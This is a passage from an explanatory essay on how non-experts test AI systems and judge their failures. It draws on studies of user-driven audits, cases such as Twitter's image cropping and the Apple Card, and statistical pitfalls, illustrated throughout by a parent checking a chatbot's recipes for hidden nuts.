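A guess is often partly right. Suppose a chatbot makes mistakes with 10 kinds of dish out of 100, and the parent suspects 10 kinds but is right about only five of them. If the parent tests a suspected dish, there is a 5 in 10 chance that the result will contradict the guess. If they test an unsuspected dish, the chance is 5 in 90, or about 6%. More generally, suppose the guess and the truth each cover a share q of all cases, and a share d of all cases fits the guess but not the truth. A positive test, which checks a case inside the guess, exposes the error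 with probability d/q, and a test outside the guess does so with probability d/(1 − q). Positive tests are therefore more likely to expose the error whenever q is less than one half. Klayman and Ha conclude that they are often a sensible default because the things people try to identify are usually rare, which is also true of a good chatbot's failures.

The parent's missed faults are more dangerous than their mistaken suspicions. Half of the suspicions are wrong, but finding that out would only save the parent some worry. The five kinds of dish that fail without the parent suspecting them could put the child in hospital, and the parent will find those only by testing dishes that seem safe. Someone who wants to support an existence claim should start with the dishes they suspect, where half the tests would turn up a fault. For a rate claim, they need to test ordinary dishes in their ordinary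 proportions, even though most of those tests will pass and seem like a waste of time.

### How experience guides the search

A "positive" test is one that fits the tester's guess, so a person who suspects that a system is biased and looks for examples is running positive tests, as is someone who expects it to do well and looks for successes. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people search for examples of bias. They chose 23 everyday users, aged 20 to 64, from 65 applicants to cover a wide range of backgrounds, though no applicant described themselves as very conservative. At least one participant was studying computer science. Each participant spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud, and 22 of them then kept a two-week diary of possibly harmful behavior by online systems.

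Most participants drew on their own background, people close to them or media they had seen to look for biases. A plus-size participant noticed that the pictures for "group of people" left out larger bodies. Another searched for images of a maid because of the film *The Help*, in which the maids are Black women. One thought of searching for gamers after talking with a partner about how few women there are in gaming. Participants usually spotted the biases that the researchers had expected in the set tasks, and pointed out some that the researchers had missed.

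The main advantage of a user's own test is that people who have lived with a problem think of test items that a developer would not. But their experience also limits coverage. A parent whose child once reacted to a pesto sandwich will test pesto, but if they never cook Indian food, they may not think of korma, which often contains almonds or cashews.

Experience also affected the scoring. When the task was to find a picture of a beautiful woman, one participant thought everybody was represented, while many others complained about the lack of racial diversity. Participants sometimes took one or two pictures of a minority as a sign that the results were unbalanced, and sometimes as a sign that everyone was included. They also disagreed about what counts as fair. One thought a page of white male professors would be fair if most professors are white men, while others wanted search results to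 be more diverse than reality. None of these standards is obviously wrong, but people who don't choose one before looking can adjust their standard to fit the pictures.

Some participants ran a search because they expected it to show a certain bias, then concluded with little or no evidence that they were right. DeVos and colleagues suggest that this may be confirmation bias. But five participants were surprised not to find the bias they expected, including one who searched for "cooking" expecting to see mostly women and decided that the results were fine.

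Without any training, 14 of the 23 also compared results to make sense of what they saw. One participant searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to see how the pictures differed. This is a simple controlled comparison, and a parent could do the same by sending a recipe request with and without the allergy. Google Images makes such comparisons easy because it shows dozens of results at once, so a lopsided pattern stands out. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so its user would have to repeat each request many times to see a pattern.

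The diaries produced 160 reports. Participants came across 74 of the cases in everyday use and found the other 86 by looking for them. The reports are better seen as unconfirmed leads, because DeVos and colleagues paid $5 per report for up to six reports, encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about, and analyzed the reports for themes without checking how many were right. Only 84 included any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was involved. Someone would still need to reproduce each case before it could support even the claim that a fault exists.

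### Satisfaction as the scoring rule

Many people never formulate a scoring rule and judge the system by whether a conversation left them pleased or annoyed. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on how well this works. They built a browser extension that lets ChatGPT users submit a conversation along with its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 26 students at one American university submitted 206 reports. Removing those whose transcripts were no longer available left 194 conversations from 25 students.

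Students rated the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average and gave 80% of them a 4 or a 5. In 45 of the 194 conversations, about 23%, students indicated in a note or rating that ChatGPT had not met their goal. One student asked for 25 reputable sources, found only four useful, and still gave a 4. Another sent 16 follow-up messages and noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, but also gave a 4.

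Scoring the conversations by rating alone would miss some of the 45 failures the researchers identified. If a 4 or 5 counted as a pass, the rule would mark only 39 conversations as failures, so it would miss at least six. If only a 1 or 2 counted as a fail, it would catch at most 12 of the 45. Ratings do carry some information, since failed conversations averaged 3.02 and the others 4.54, but part of that gap exists because the researchers used low ratings as one sign of failure.

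Students' satisfaction also varied with the kind of failure. Conversations in which ChatGPT misunderstood the request averaged 2.80, and those that kept returning to the same point averaged 2.60. Conversations with factual errors averaged 3.57. There were only seven of these, but their ratings were probably higher because students noticed just some of the errors. Errors that a student never noticed would not be counted as failures, because Ojewale and colleagues did not infer failure from the transcript alone. Satisfaction ratings therefore drop more for answers that annoy users than for answers that mislead them. A parent who overlooked the almond flour in a clear, friendly macaron recipe would give it a 5.

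The scoring rule for a personal-fit claim can still include satisfaction. For a claim about safety or accuracy, the parent needs a separate question with a definite answer, such as "Does the ingredient list contain anything on the clinic's list?" They can still record how much they liked the recipe, as long as it doesn't affect the safety or accuracy score.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A bad first answer gives the student a reason to write again, and harder tasks need more messages, so this difference does not show that longer conversations make ChatGPT worse. In some notes, students describe repeatedly trying to correct the model before giving up. Still, a test of only single requests leaves out the kind of conversation in which most of these failures occurred. The parent's test should include some follow-up requests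 that come up in a real kitchen, such as asking for a butter substitute or something crunchy to put on top.

The 23% is not a reliable estimate of ChatGPT's failure rate, even for these students, because they chose which conversations to submit. The researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, both good and bad, and students sent in about eight each on average over two weeks. The true failure rate was lower if they left out many routine successes, and higher if they left out failures that they forgot or never noticed. The comparison between long and short conversations has the same weakness, and the 194 conversations are not independent because each student contributed several. The mismatch between ratings and outcomes is better supported, because a few clear cases are enough to show that a user can be satisfied despite being poorly served.

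Anyone who judges a chatbot from memory relies on the same kind of self-selected sample, but without the transcripts. The recipe that went badly wrong and the one everybody loved are easier to recall than the thirty in between. The parent can avoid this by deciding in advance to save every recipe request for a month, or every third one, and marking every one saved.

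## User-run tests that were later investigated

Most people never learn whether their test of an AI system led them to the right conclusion. But in a few cases, so many users posted tests or complaints that a company or regulator examined the same question with far more data. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 cases of such auditing, in which people noticed apparently harmful behavior while using a system normally and then looked into it. Two of these cases, Twitter's image cropping and the Apple Card, later led to large inquiries. Complaints about the chatbot Claude led its developer, Anthropic, to publish findings in 2025 and 2026.

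### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used to crop large photos automatically for previews. A machine-learning model predicted how likely people were to look at each point in a picture, and Twitter centered the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted a screenshot of himself and a Black colleague on a video call. The preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture so that the two men switched sides, and the preview still showed only him.

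Other users joined in. One put photos of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, so that the preview could show only one of them. It showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that this might be because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, the user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

Each swap ruled out a rival explanation, and one run of each was enough because the model always crops the same image in the same way. The tests therefore showed that Twitter could crop out a Black man and keep a white one. But the same two faces appeared throughout, so all the variations amount to one test item. The faces also differed in more than skin color. One participant proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, which would have tested skin color more directly.

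Many users drew a broader conclusion, that the model favored white people over Black people. This is a rate claim, and Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested it from inside the company. They drew random pairs of celebrity photos, joined each pair side by side, and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as differences from an even split, which work out as follows:

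| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| Women and men | 58% |

The users were right about the direction, but the difference was much smaller than their examples suggested. The model chose the white person in 54% of pairs and the Black person in 46%. Even a model with no preference would choose the white person in half of all pairs, so thousands of people trying their own photos could have produced hundreds of examples like the one with McConnell. People whose tests showed nothing unusual had less reason to post them.

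The collection had only 213 photos of white women, so each appeared in about 47 of the 10,000 trials. The narrow margin of error that Yee and colleagues report, one percentage point either way, applies to this set of photos and not to everything people post on Twitter.

A Twitter user's test with different photos gave the opposite result. In 92 trials using faces from a research collection on a plain white background, the model chose the Black person more often. Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responds to contrast. Most of their celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and a white background would reverse the effect. They call this explanation speculative. Chance could also explain the result, because a model that chooses white faces 54% of the time would still choose more Black faces in about one in five tests of 92 trials. But when Yee and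 colleagues had the model score each photo separately instead of joining the pairs, the preference for white people shrank among women and reversed among men.

Twitter had tested the model before launching it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that the test used 200 trials for each pair of groups and showed no racial or gender bias. Shen and colleagues think Twitter missed the problem because people used the cropping in ways the company had not anticipated. The test's small size alone may explain the miss, since 200 trials have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 54% preference.

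Users had also complained that previews cut off women's heads and focused on their bodies. In one news outlet's picture of two women and two men, the preview cut off only the women's heads. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each gender, chosen because they were more likely to be cropped away from the head. At most three crops per gender missed the head, and these centered on things like jersey numbers and badges. The news outlet's picture shows that such crops did occur, but the check does not support the explanation that the model favors women's bodies. The check was too small to rule out a modest difference between men and women, and Yee and colleagues call it preliminary.

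In May 2021 Twitter stopped automatically cropping photos of standard shapes. The company said people should decide how to crop their own pictures, a reason that would apply even if the model treated every group equally.

### How evidence builds up among many users

Shen and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of audit. In an instance-based audit, one case is enough to justify a fix, as when Google Photos labeled a picture of Black people "gorillas". In a comparison-based audit, people have to compare many cases to establish a pattern. The cropping tests were persuasive as individual cases, but users often used them to argue for a pattern.

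A large group can be very good at suggesting alternative explanations. Twitter users tested background color, image contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. One user suggested that the model favored the stronger contrast between facial features and light skin, months before Yee and colleagues published a similar explanation.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, examined how users divide the work of auditing algorithms. They collected 17,984 tweets from four cases, labeled 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate, so the smaller shares below are rough.

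| What the tweet mainly did | Image cropping (11,323 tweets) | Apple Card (2,408 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted, usually with emotion | 69% | 0.3% |
| Gave evidence for or against an explanation | 10% | 4% |
| Put the case in a wider context | 8% | 11% |
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 6% | 0.3% |
| Passed on news or information | 5% | 85% |

About 94% of the people who tweeted about image cropping did so only once. The shares imply roughly 1,100 tweets with evidence, but people chose their own photos, many reused the same two politicians, and the tweets leave out any tests people didn't post. More tweets of this kind would therefore not have shown whether the true figure was 50% or 54%. Shen and colleagues identify the lack of a way to combine findings as a major problem in all four cases they studied closely, and suggest that some participants act as "synthesizers" who summarize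 what the others have found.

Many of the people in the cropping case were not typical lay users. Shen and colleagues say many had some technical expertise, though few knew much about algorithms of this kind. Of the ten accounts that tweeted most about the case, Li and colleagues classed seven as experts because their profiles showed a research, scientific or technical background.

### The Apple Card

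In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where married couples generally own property jointly. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his own limit and his wife's. Hansson concluded that the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, discriminated against women.

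Comparing a husband and wife who share their money is an imperfect test of sex bias, because a lender also looks at each person's own borrowing history. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one of them was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Although a Twitter user could swap two politicians' ties, Hansson could not resubmit his wife's application with only her sex changed.

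Collecting more couples would not have solved this. If husbands are named on the mortgage more often than wives, the same difference in borrowing history would affect the whole collection. Couples in which the wife got the higher limit also had little reason to join a discussion about bias against women.

The regulator analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, which can compare men and women while accounting for differences in their credit records. It found similar outcomes for men and women with equivalent credit characteristics and no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The bank could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. So Hansson was right that the system could offer a wife far less than her husband, but the inquiry did not support the claim that women generally got worse terms than equally creditworthy men. It did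 support the more modest complaint that customers could not get a proper explanation of their credit limits.

The result depends on what counts as "equally creditworthy". The regulator notes that credit scores can reflect past discrimination. If a woman has a thin credit history because the mortgage was always in her husband's name, a regression that controls for credit history attributes her lower limit to that history. This analysis answers the regulator's legal question, but it doesn't show whether women receive less credit overall. Li and colleagues quote the journalist Liz O'Sullivan, who argued that the inquiry fell far short of the standards of modern algorithm auditors. She was certain that the algorithm discriminated, but acknowledged that researchers would need access to the model and its data to confirm it.

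### Reports that Claude had got worse

Users can't easily test the claim that a model "used to be better", because the old version is usually gone. In August 2025, some Claude users began reporting that its answers had gotten worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, as the reports became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

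The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose weaker responses more often than they should have. One bug affected what Anthropic called "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, according to Willison (2025), and its impact grew from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

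The comparison claim therefore held only for some requests at some times. A test of ten requests will usually miss a bug that affects one request in a hundred, so most users who tested carefully would correctly report finding nothing wrong. The growing number of complaints was more informative than any one user's test.

Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users can notice that answers have deteriorated, but they can't tell from the answers alone whether the cause is a bug or a decision to save money. They have to rely on an explanation from the company, which has an interest in what that explanation is.

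A similar dispute arose in 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose users are mostly technical. By mid-April, Fortune (2026) was reporting anger among them. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, responded that the company had lowered the model's default effort level to "medium" in early March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) later traced the complaints to this change and two others.

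The second change, on March 26, was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour away. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug instead repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. A user who tested Claude Code with ten requests in new sessions would not have triggered it, because it affected only sessions resumed after that long a break.

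The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep answers short. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests during the investigation found a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. This change can't explain complaints from March. Its effect was also probably too small for any one user to measure, because reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 items for each version.

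Users correctly noticed that Claude Code had got worse, but some wrongly blamed the model. All three changes were in the software around it, and Anthropic found no problem in the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the models. Someone who had saved a set of requests in February and repeated them through the API in April could have correctly concluded that the model was as good as before, even though Claude Code was still performing worse. To check a complaint about a product, the user has to repeat the test in that product with the same settings.

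### A flawed test by experts

Saved requests can also mislead if they all have the same right answer. For their 2023 paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The right answer was the same for all 500. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

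All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. A change from the first behavior to the second would look like a total loss of ability, although neither model's answers would depend on the number it was given. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both would score 50%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, made this criticism in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They tested non-prime numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They concluded that the model's behavior had changed but that the test did not show a loss of capability.

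Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes. On this larger test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer can't score 84% on a balanced test, so the result suggests that the March version had some real ability under these conditions, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But Chen and colleagues partly attribute the fall to the June version being less willing to follow an instruction to think step by step, which is again a change in habit. The results still support a weaker comparison claim, that the June version did worse on this task when asked in this way.

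A parent could make the same mistake by showing a chatbot ten recipes that all contain nuts and asking whether each is safe for their nut-allergic child. A chatbot that calls every recipe unsafe would get all ten right. Including ten safe recipes would expose this, and the parent should report the scores for safe and unsafe recipes separately.

### Which tests get investigated

These cases are not a random sample of users' tests, so we can't use them to estimate how often such tests are right. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases, and Li and colleagues chose highly visible ones. Companies also decide which complaints about their own products to investigate and whether to publish the results. They may never announce that they found nothing wrong, which would make users look more accurate than they are. They may also fix embarrassing faults quietly, which would make users look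 less accurate than they are.

Publicity is a poor guide to whether a complaint is well supported. From about 2011, small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. Shen and colleagues report that the accusations led to almost 700 lawsuits, none successful, and that the case against Yelp failed for lack of scientific evidence. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this by filling in the form, but hardly anyone outside the site noticed. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

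## Experiments on helping non-experts find failures

Colin Madland noticed the fault in Twitter's cropping by chance. Several research groups have built software that helps people look for failures deliberately, and have tested it with people who have little or no technical training. In the most informative experiments, the researchers already knew which outputs were wrong, so they could count both the failures each person found and the ones they missed.

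### Choosing which outputs to check first

In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied people checking a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier labeled posts from online discussion groups as being about cars, motorcycles, computers or religion. Trained on 120 labeled posts, it labeled about 85% of new posts correctly, so a set of 200 contained about 30 mistakes.

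The 48 participants came from a university-wide request for volunteers. None was majoring in computer science or had gone beyond its introductory course, and all but eight were students. Each participant used four versions of the software, with ten minutes per version to find the classifier's mistakes in a new set of 200 posts. One version let participants sort the posts and mark labels right or wrong, but gave no advice on where to look. The other three each used a different method to highlight posts that the classifier was likely to have mislabeled. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues call these methods Confidence, Similarity and Relevance in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment.

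Confidence ranks posts by the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen topic, lowest first. For each post, the classifier calculates a probability for each of the four topics and chooses the most probable one. A post labeled "cars" with a probability of 35% comes before one labeled "cars" with 95%.

Similarity looks for posts unlike the 120 used to train the classifier. The software turns each post into a list of word counts and calculates its distance from every training post as 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), where a and b are the two posts' lists. The distance is 0 if two posts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common. The software averages each post's distances and puts the post with the highest average first.

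Relevance prioritizes posts that give the classifier little information. The software finds the 20 words that best distinguish the topics, counts how many of them each post contains, and lists the posts with the fewest first.

| Version of the software | Mistakes found, out of 30 | Participants' rating of their own success, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Similarity | 10.3 | 13.3 |
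| Relevance | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| No suggestions | 6.5 | 11.4 |

All three methods helped, and chance is unlikely to explain the gains. Differences in skill between participants can't explain them either, because everyone used all four versions, in varying order. But the versions with suggestions also copied participants' marks to similar posts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking alone contributed. Even with Confidence, participants found only about 40% of the mistakes in ten minutes.

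The ratings in the last column are a poor measure of how many mistakes participants found. Without suggestions, participants had no way to see what they had missed. They found about half as many mistakes as with Confidence but rated their success only two points lower.

Participants also misjudged some of the posts they checked. Groce and colleagues compared each mark with the discussion group where the post's writer had submitted it. "Right" marks agreed with this reference 94% of the time and "maybe right" marks 81%. "Wrong" marks agreed 77% of the time and "maybe wrong" marks only 43%, perhaps because some people used "maybe wrong" to remind themselves to come back later.

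The 94% agreement with the reference is less impressive given that someone who marked every label "right" without reading anything would have reached about 85%. From the average number of marks, I estimate that participants looked at and approved roughly three mislabeled posts per session. Some of those may be errors in the reference, since the posts dated from 1994 and a few were hard to classify without knowing the period.

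The three methods also help people find different mistakes. One of the hardest to spot was in a short message asking whether anyone knew about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier labeled it "computers" with high confidence, so the Confidence method ranked it near the bottom. Only 9 of the 24 people who had this message in their Confidence session found the mistake. The Relevance method ranked it at the top because it contained none of the 20 telling words, and 19 of 23 people found the mistake. Ranking by uncertainty tends to miss the cases where a system is confidently wrong, which are also the cases users are least likely to question.

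Before their experiment with people, Groce and colleagues simulated testing strategies, including two they thought users might adopt on their own. One checks the most typical examples of each category, much as a parent does by starting with "nut-free brownies", and the other checks the posts with the most telling words. Neither usually did better than picking posts at random, and sometimes they did worse, because even a poor classifier gets typical cases right.

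To save participants effort, the software copied each mark they made to unchecked posts that had the same label and similar wording. On average, a participant's 55 actions covered 117 of the 200 posts. The copied "right" marks agreed with the reference 92% of the time, and Kulesza and colleagues conclude that users could safely skip those posts. That seems too generous, since marking every post "right" would have agreed 85% of the time. With about 55 copied "right" marks per session, a user who skipped all those posts would miss roughly four of the 30 mistakes. The copied "wrong" marks agreed with the reference only 19% of the time.

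### Predicting what a user would say

IndieLabel takes the idea of extending a few marks much further. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (*End-User Audits*, 2022) built it so that people without technical training could examine an entire system instead of collecting anecdotes about it. They tested it on Perspective API, which scores how toxic an online comment is. News publishers use these scores to reject comments or send them to a moderator.

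The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and acceptable. IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It does this with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, using patterns in the individual ratings that many people gave to the comments in Perspective's training data. The user can then pick a topic, see where Perspective's scores differ from their predicted ratings, read those comments and write a report for the developer.

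Lam and colleagues gave the tool to 17 non-technical participants. The participants found problems that experts' audits had already identified, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective under-flagged veiled hate speech and over-flagged slurs that have been reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. Participants sometimes disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case. A developer who knows about this disagreement still can't satisfy both groups, but can make an informed choice between them.

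The main risk is that the predicted ratings don't match the user's own views. Suppose each comment is rated either toxic or not toxic, and a user disagrees with Perspective about 100 comments out of 1,000. Suppose also that the prediction gets the user's view wrong on 20% of the comments they disagree about and 20% of those they agree about. IndieLabel would show 80 of the 100 real disagreements, plus 180 false ones from the 900 comments on which the user and Perspective agree. Fewer than a third of the 260 disagreements shown would be real, and the apparent rate of disagreement would be 26% instead of 10%.

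The 20% is only an illustration, but individual opinions about toxicity are hard to predict. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) describes models that predict each person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. One baseline model was off by 0.81 points on average, even with information about the rater. Near the border, an error of that size could easily turn "acceptable" into "toxic". IndieLabel uses a different model, so its error could be larger or smaller.

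Users can protect themselves by reading each comment before they report it. If they still disagree with Perspective, the disagreement is real, regardless of how the tool found it. The totals for a whole topic are less reliable, because most of the ratings behind them are predictions that the user has not checked.

This approach also depends on the user's opinion being the right standard. That is reasonable for deciding what one's own community should tolerate, but not for judging whether recipes are safe for someone with an allergy, because accurately predicting the parent's marks would repeat the parent's mistakes across thousands of recipes.

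### From classifiers to chatbots

Groce and colleagues' methods select from existing inputs, such as the unread messages in an inbox, but someone testing a chatbot usually has to come up with the inputs. The family's old chats can partly substitute, but they don't include dishes nobody has asked for yet.

The Confidence method is also harder to use. An ordinary chat window doesn't show how probable the chatbot's answer is, and a recipe with almond flour can read as smoothly as one without. The parent could send a request several times and treat conflicting answers as a sign of low confidence. But a chatbot that makes the same mistake every time would look confident, so this version would miss the mistake, as the original method would.

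The other two methods are easier to adapt. The parent can't compare a request with the chatbot's training data, as Similarity requires, but can look for dishes unlike the ones already tested. To adapt Relevance, the parent can start with requests that contain few clues about nuts, such as the earlier macaron request. Both adaptations are guesses by analogy, and the experiment with discussion posts can't show how well they would work.

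Participants chose among four topics and made 55 marks and corrections in ten minutes, or one every 11 seconds. Checking a recipe properly also takes longer than that. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether people would test this systematically without a researcher asking them to, and the habits of unaided users give little reason to expect that they would.

Some newer tools help users invent test inputs. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaTest++, in which a language model proposes test inputs and the user judges the outputs and sorts the tests into topics. Users can also describe in plain English the kind of test they want next. The participants, whose experience with AI ranged from none to about ten years, tested GPT-3 and a commercial program that detects whether a text is positive or negative. They found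 failures in 26 topics, some already known from formal audits and some not. The analysis was mainly qualitative, so it shows that people can work this way but doesn't measure how many more failures they find.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) focused on making users' findings useful to the people who build AI systems. Their tool for auditing text-to-image systems guides users through exploring prompts, inspecting the images, reflecting on possible harms and writing a report, which other users can discuss and verify. They evaluated the tool by observing users and collecting feedback from users and AI practitioners.

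*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with four of the same authors, briefly reports the results. Over several weeks, users, including students, found subtle failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Practitioners considered the reports actionable and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. This is encouraging, but interest is much weaker evidence than a fault that someone fixed because of a report.

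### Testing with an AI assistant

Park and colleagues later built a system in which AI helps with most of the tester's work. One component suggests prompts that might expose a failure, a detector flags possible failures in the finished conversation, and a third component drafts the report. The tester can edit or reject anything they produce.

The researchers tried this with 71 students from one course at an American university. Some studied computer science or AI and others studied subjects such as business or public policy, so not all were non-experts, but most had never deliberately tried to make an AI system fail. The students tested a simulated shopping assistant, which the researchers made by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 a short set of instructions. Each student tested it for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first.

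On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts exposed a failure without help, and 14.2% did with help. Across all students, 11 of 248 attempts exposed a failure without help, and 51 of 310 did with help. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 found nothing in either session.

The increase is hard to interpret because the students themselves judged which attempts had succeeded, and with AI help they did so after seeing the detector's output. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and some students complained of false alarms. They did not accept every flag, since they counted only 51 attempts as successes. But at the unaided success rate, 310 attempts would have produced about 14 successes. If students had wrongly accepted just 37 of the 275 flags, that would account for the entire increase.

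The prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in sessions with AI help, compared with 4.4% in sessions without it. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as several of them said, but the detector was also commenting on the results, which may have affected what they counted as failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Until someone does that, the experiment is good evidence that AI help leads people to report more failures, but weaker evidence that it leads them to find more real ones.

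Students relied on the AI for their written findings. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged, and one student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". When the detector flagged a failure, the student's category matched the detector's 96% of the time, and the severity matched 81% of the time. Students rated 43% of attempts as high or critical in severity with AI help, and 14% without it.

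The suggested prompts had a more mixed effect. The average student tried 3.3 kinds of approach with help and 2.5 without. Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had, while six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. The 71 students together covered every kind of approach even without help, so the AI broadened what each student tried but not what the group tried. The individual benefit matters more for a parent working alone. A community with many testers might lose some variety if everyone started from the same suggestions.

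Park and colleagues then showed the findings to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners wanted to know how often each kind of attempt had succeeded, whether they could replay a successful attempt after a fix, and what the testers had covered. There was no live product to repair, so the study can't show whether the practitioners would have acted on the reports.

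Replaying a failure that a user found is a good way to test a fix, but one successful replay proves little if the failure appears only in some runs. The tester should therefore record how often the failure appears before the fix, then repeat the request enough times afterwards to detect a change in that rate.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

The share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% between the two sessions, although the shopping assistant was the same in both. Both figures depend on how the students searched and how they judged the answers, so neither can be the rate at which the assistant fails ordinary shoppers.

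In Groce and colleagues' simulations, the most accurate classifier mislabeled only 3.5% of posts overall, but it mislabeled 63% of the posts that the Confidence method selected. Twenty-five posts picked at random would contain about one mistake on average, with a 41% chance of containing none. Twenty-five picked by Confidence would contain about 16. The second set is better for finding mistakes, but someone who took it for a typical sample would think the classifier's error rate was 18 times higher than it is.

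This selection doesn't weaken a claim that such mistakes exist, because each of the 16 mistakes is real however the tester found it. To support that claim, the parent can look for dishes with hidden nuts, accept suggestions from a chatbot and ignore every request that seems safe.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because it may reflect too few attempts rather than a reliable system. About half of the students found no failures in 24 minutes of testing, although their classmates reported dozens in the same assistant. Without help, a student made only three or four attempts on average, and at a success rate of about 4%, the chance that none of them finds a failure is roughly 85%.

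Selected items can also distort a claim that one chatbot is better than another. Suppose the parent saves only the requests that the old chatbot failed and sends them to a new one. The old chatbot scores zero on this set, so the new one can only match or beat it. Even the old chatbot would probably do better on a second run, because some of its failures were due to chance. A fair comparison needs requests that the parent chose without looking at either chatbot's answers.

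A parent can search for failures and estimate their rate in the same test, as long as they record how they chose the items. Say the family has 200 old recipe requests, and the parent sorts them into 40 for dishes that often contain hidden nuts and 160 for dishes that seem safe. They draw 20 at random from each group. The chatbot fails eight of the 20 risky requests and one of the 20 others.

The raw failure rate is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, but risky dishes make up half of the test and only a fifth of the family's requests. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about four percentage points. It covers only the kinds of request in the old chats and depends on the parent having marked all 40 recipes correctly. The parent doesn't need it to decide whether to keep checking recipes, because any one of the nine failures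 is reason enough if rechecking the ingredients confirms it.

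## Experiments on whether non-experts can judge the answers

The accuracy of the parent's 12% estimate depends on how accurately they marked the 40 recipes. Several research groups have checked untrained people's judgments of AI systems' answers against those of trained judges.

### Comfort, new perspectives and agreement

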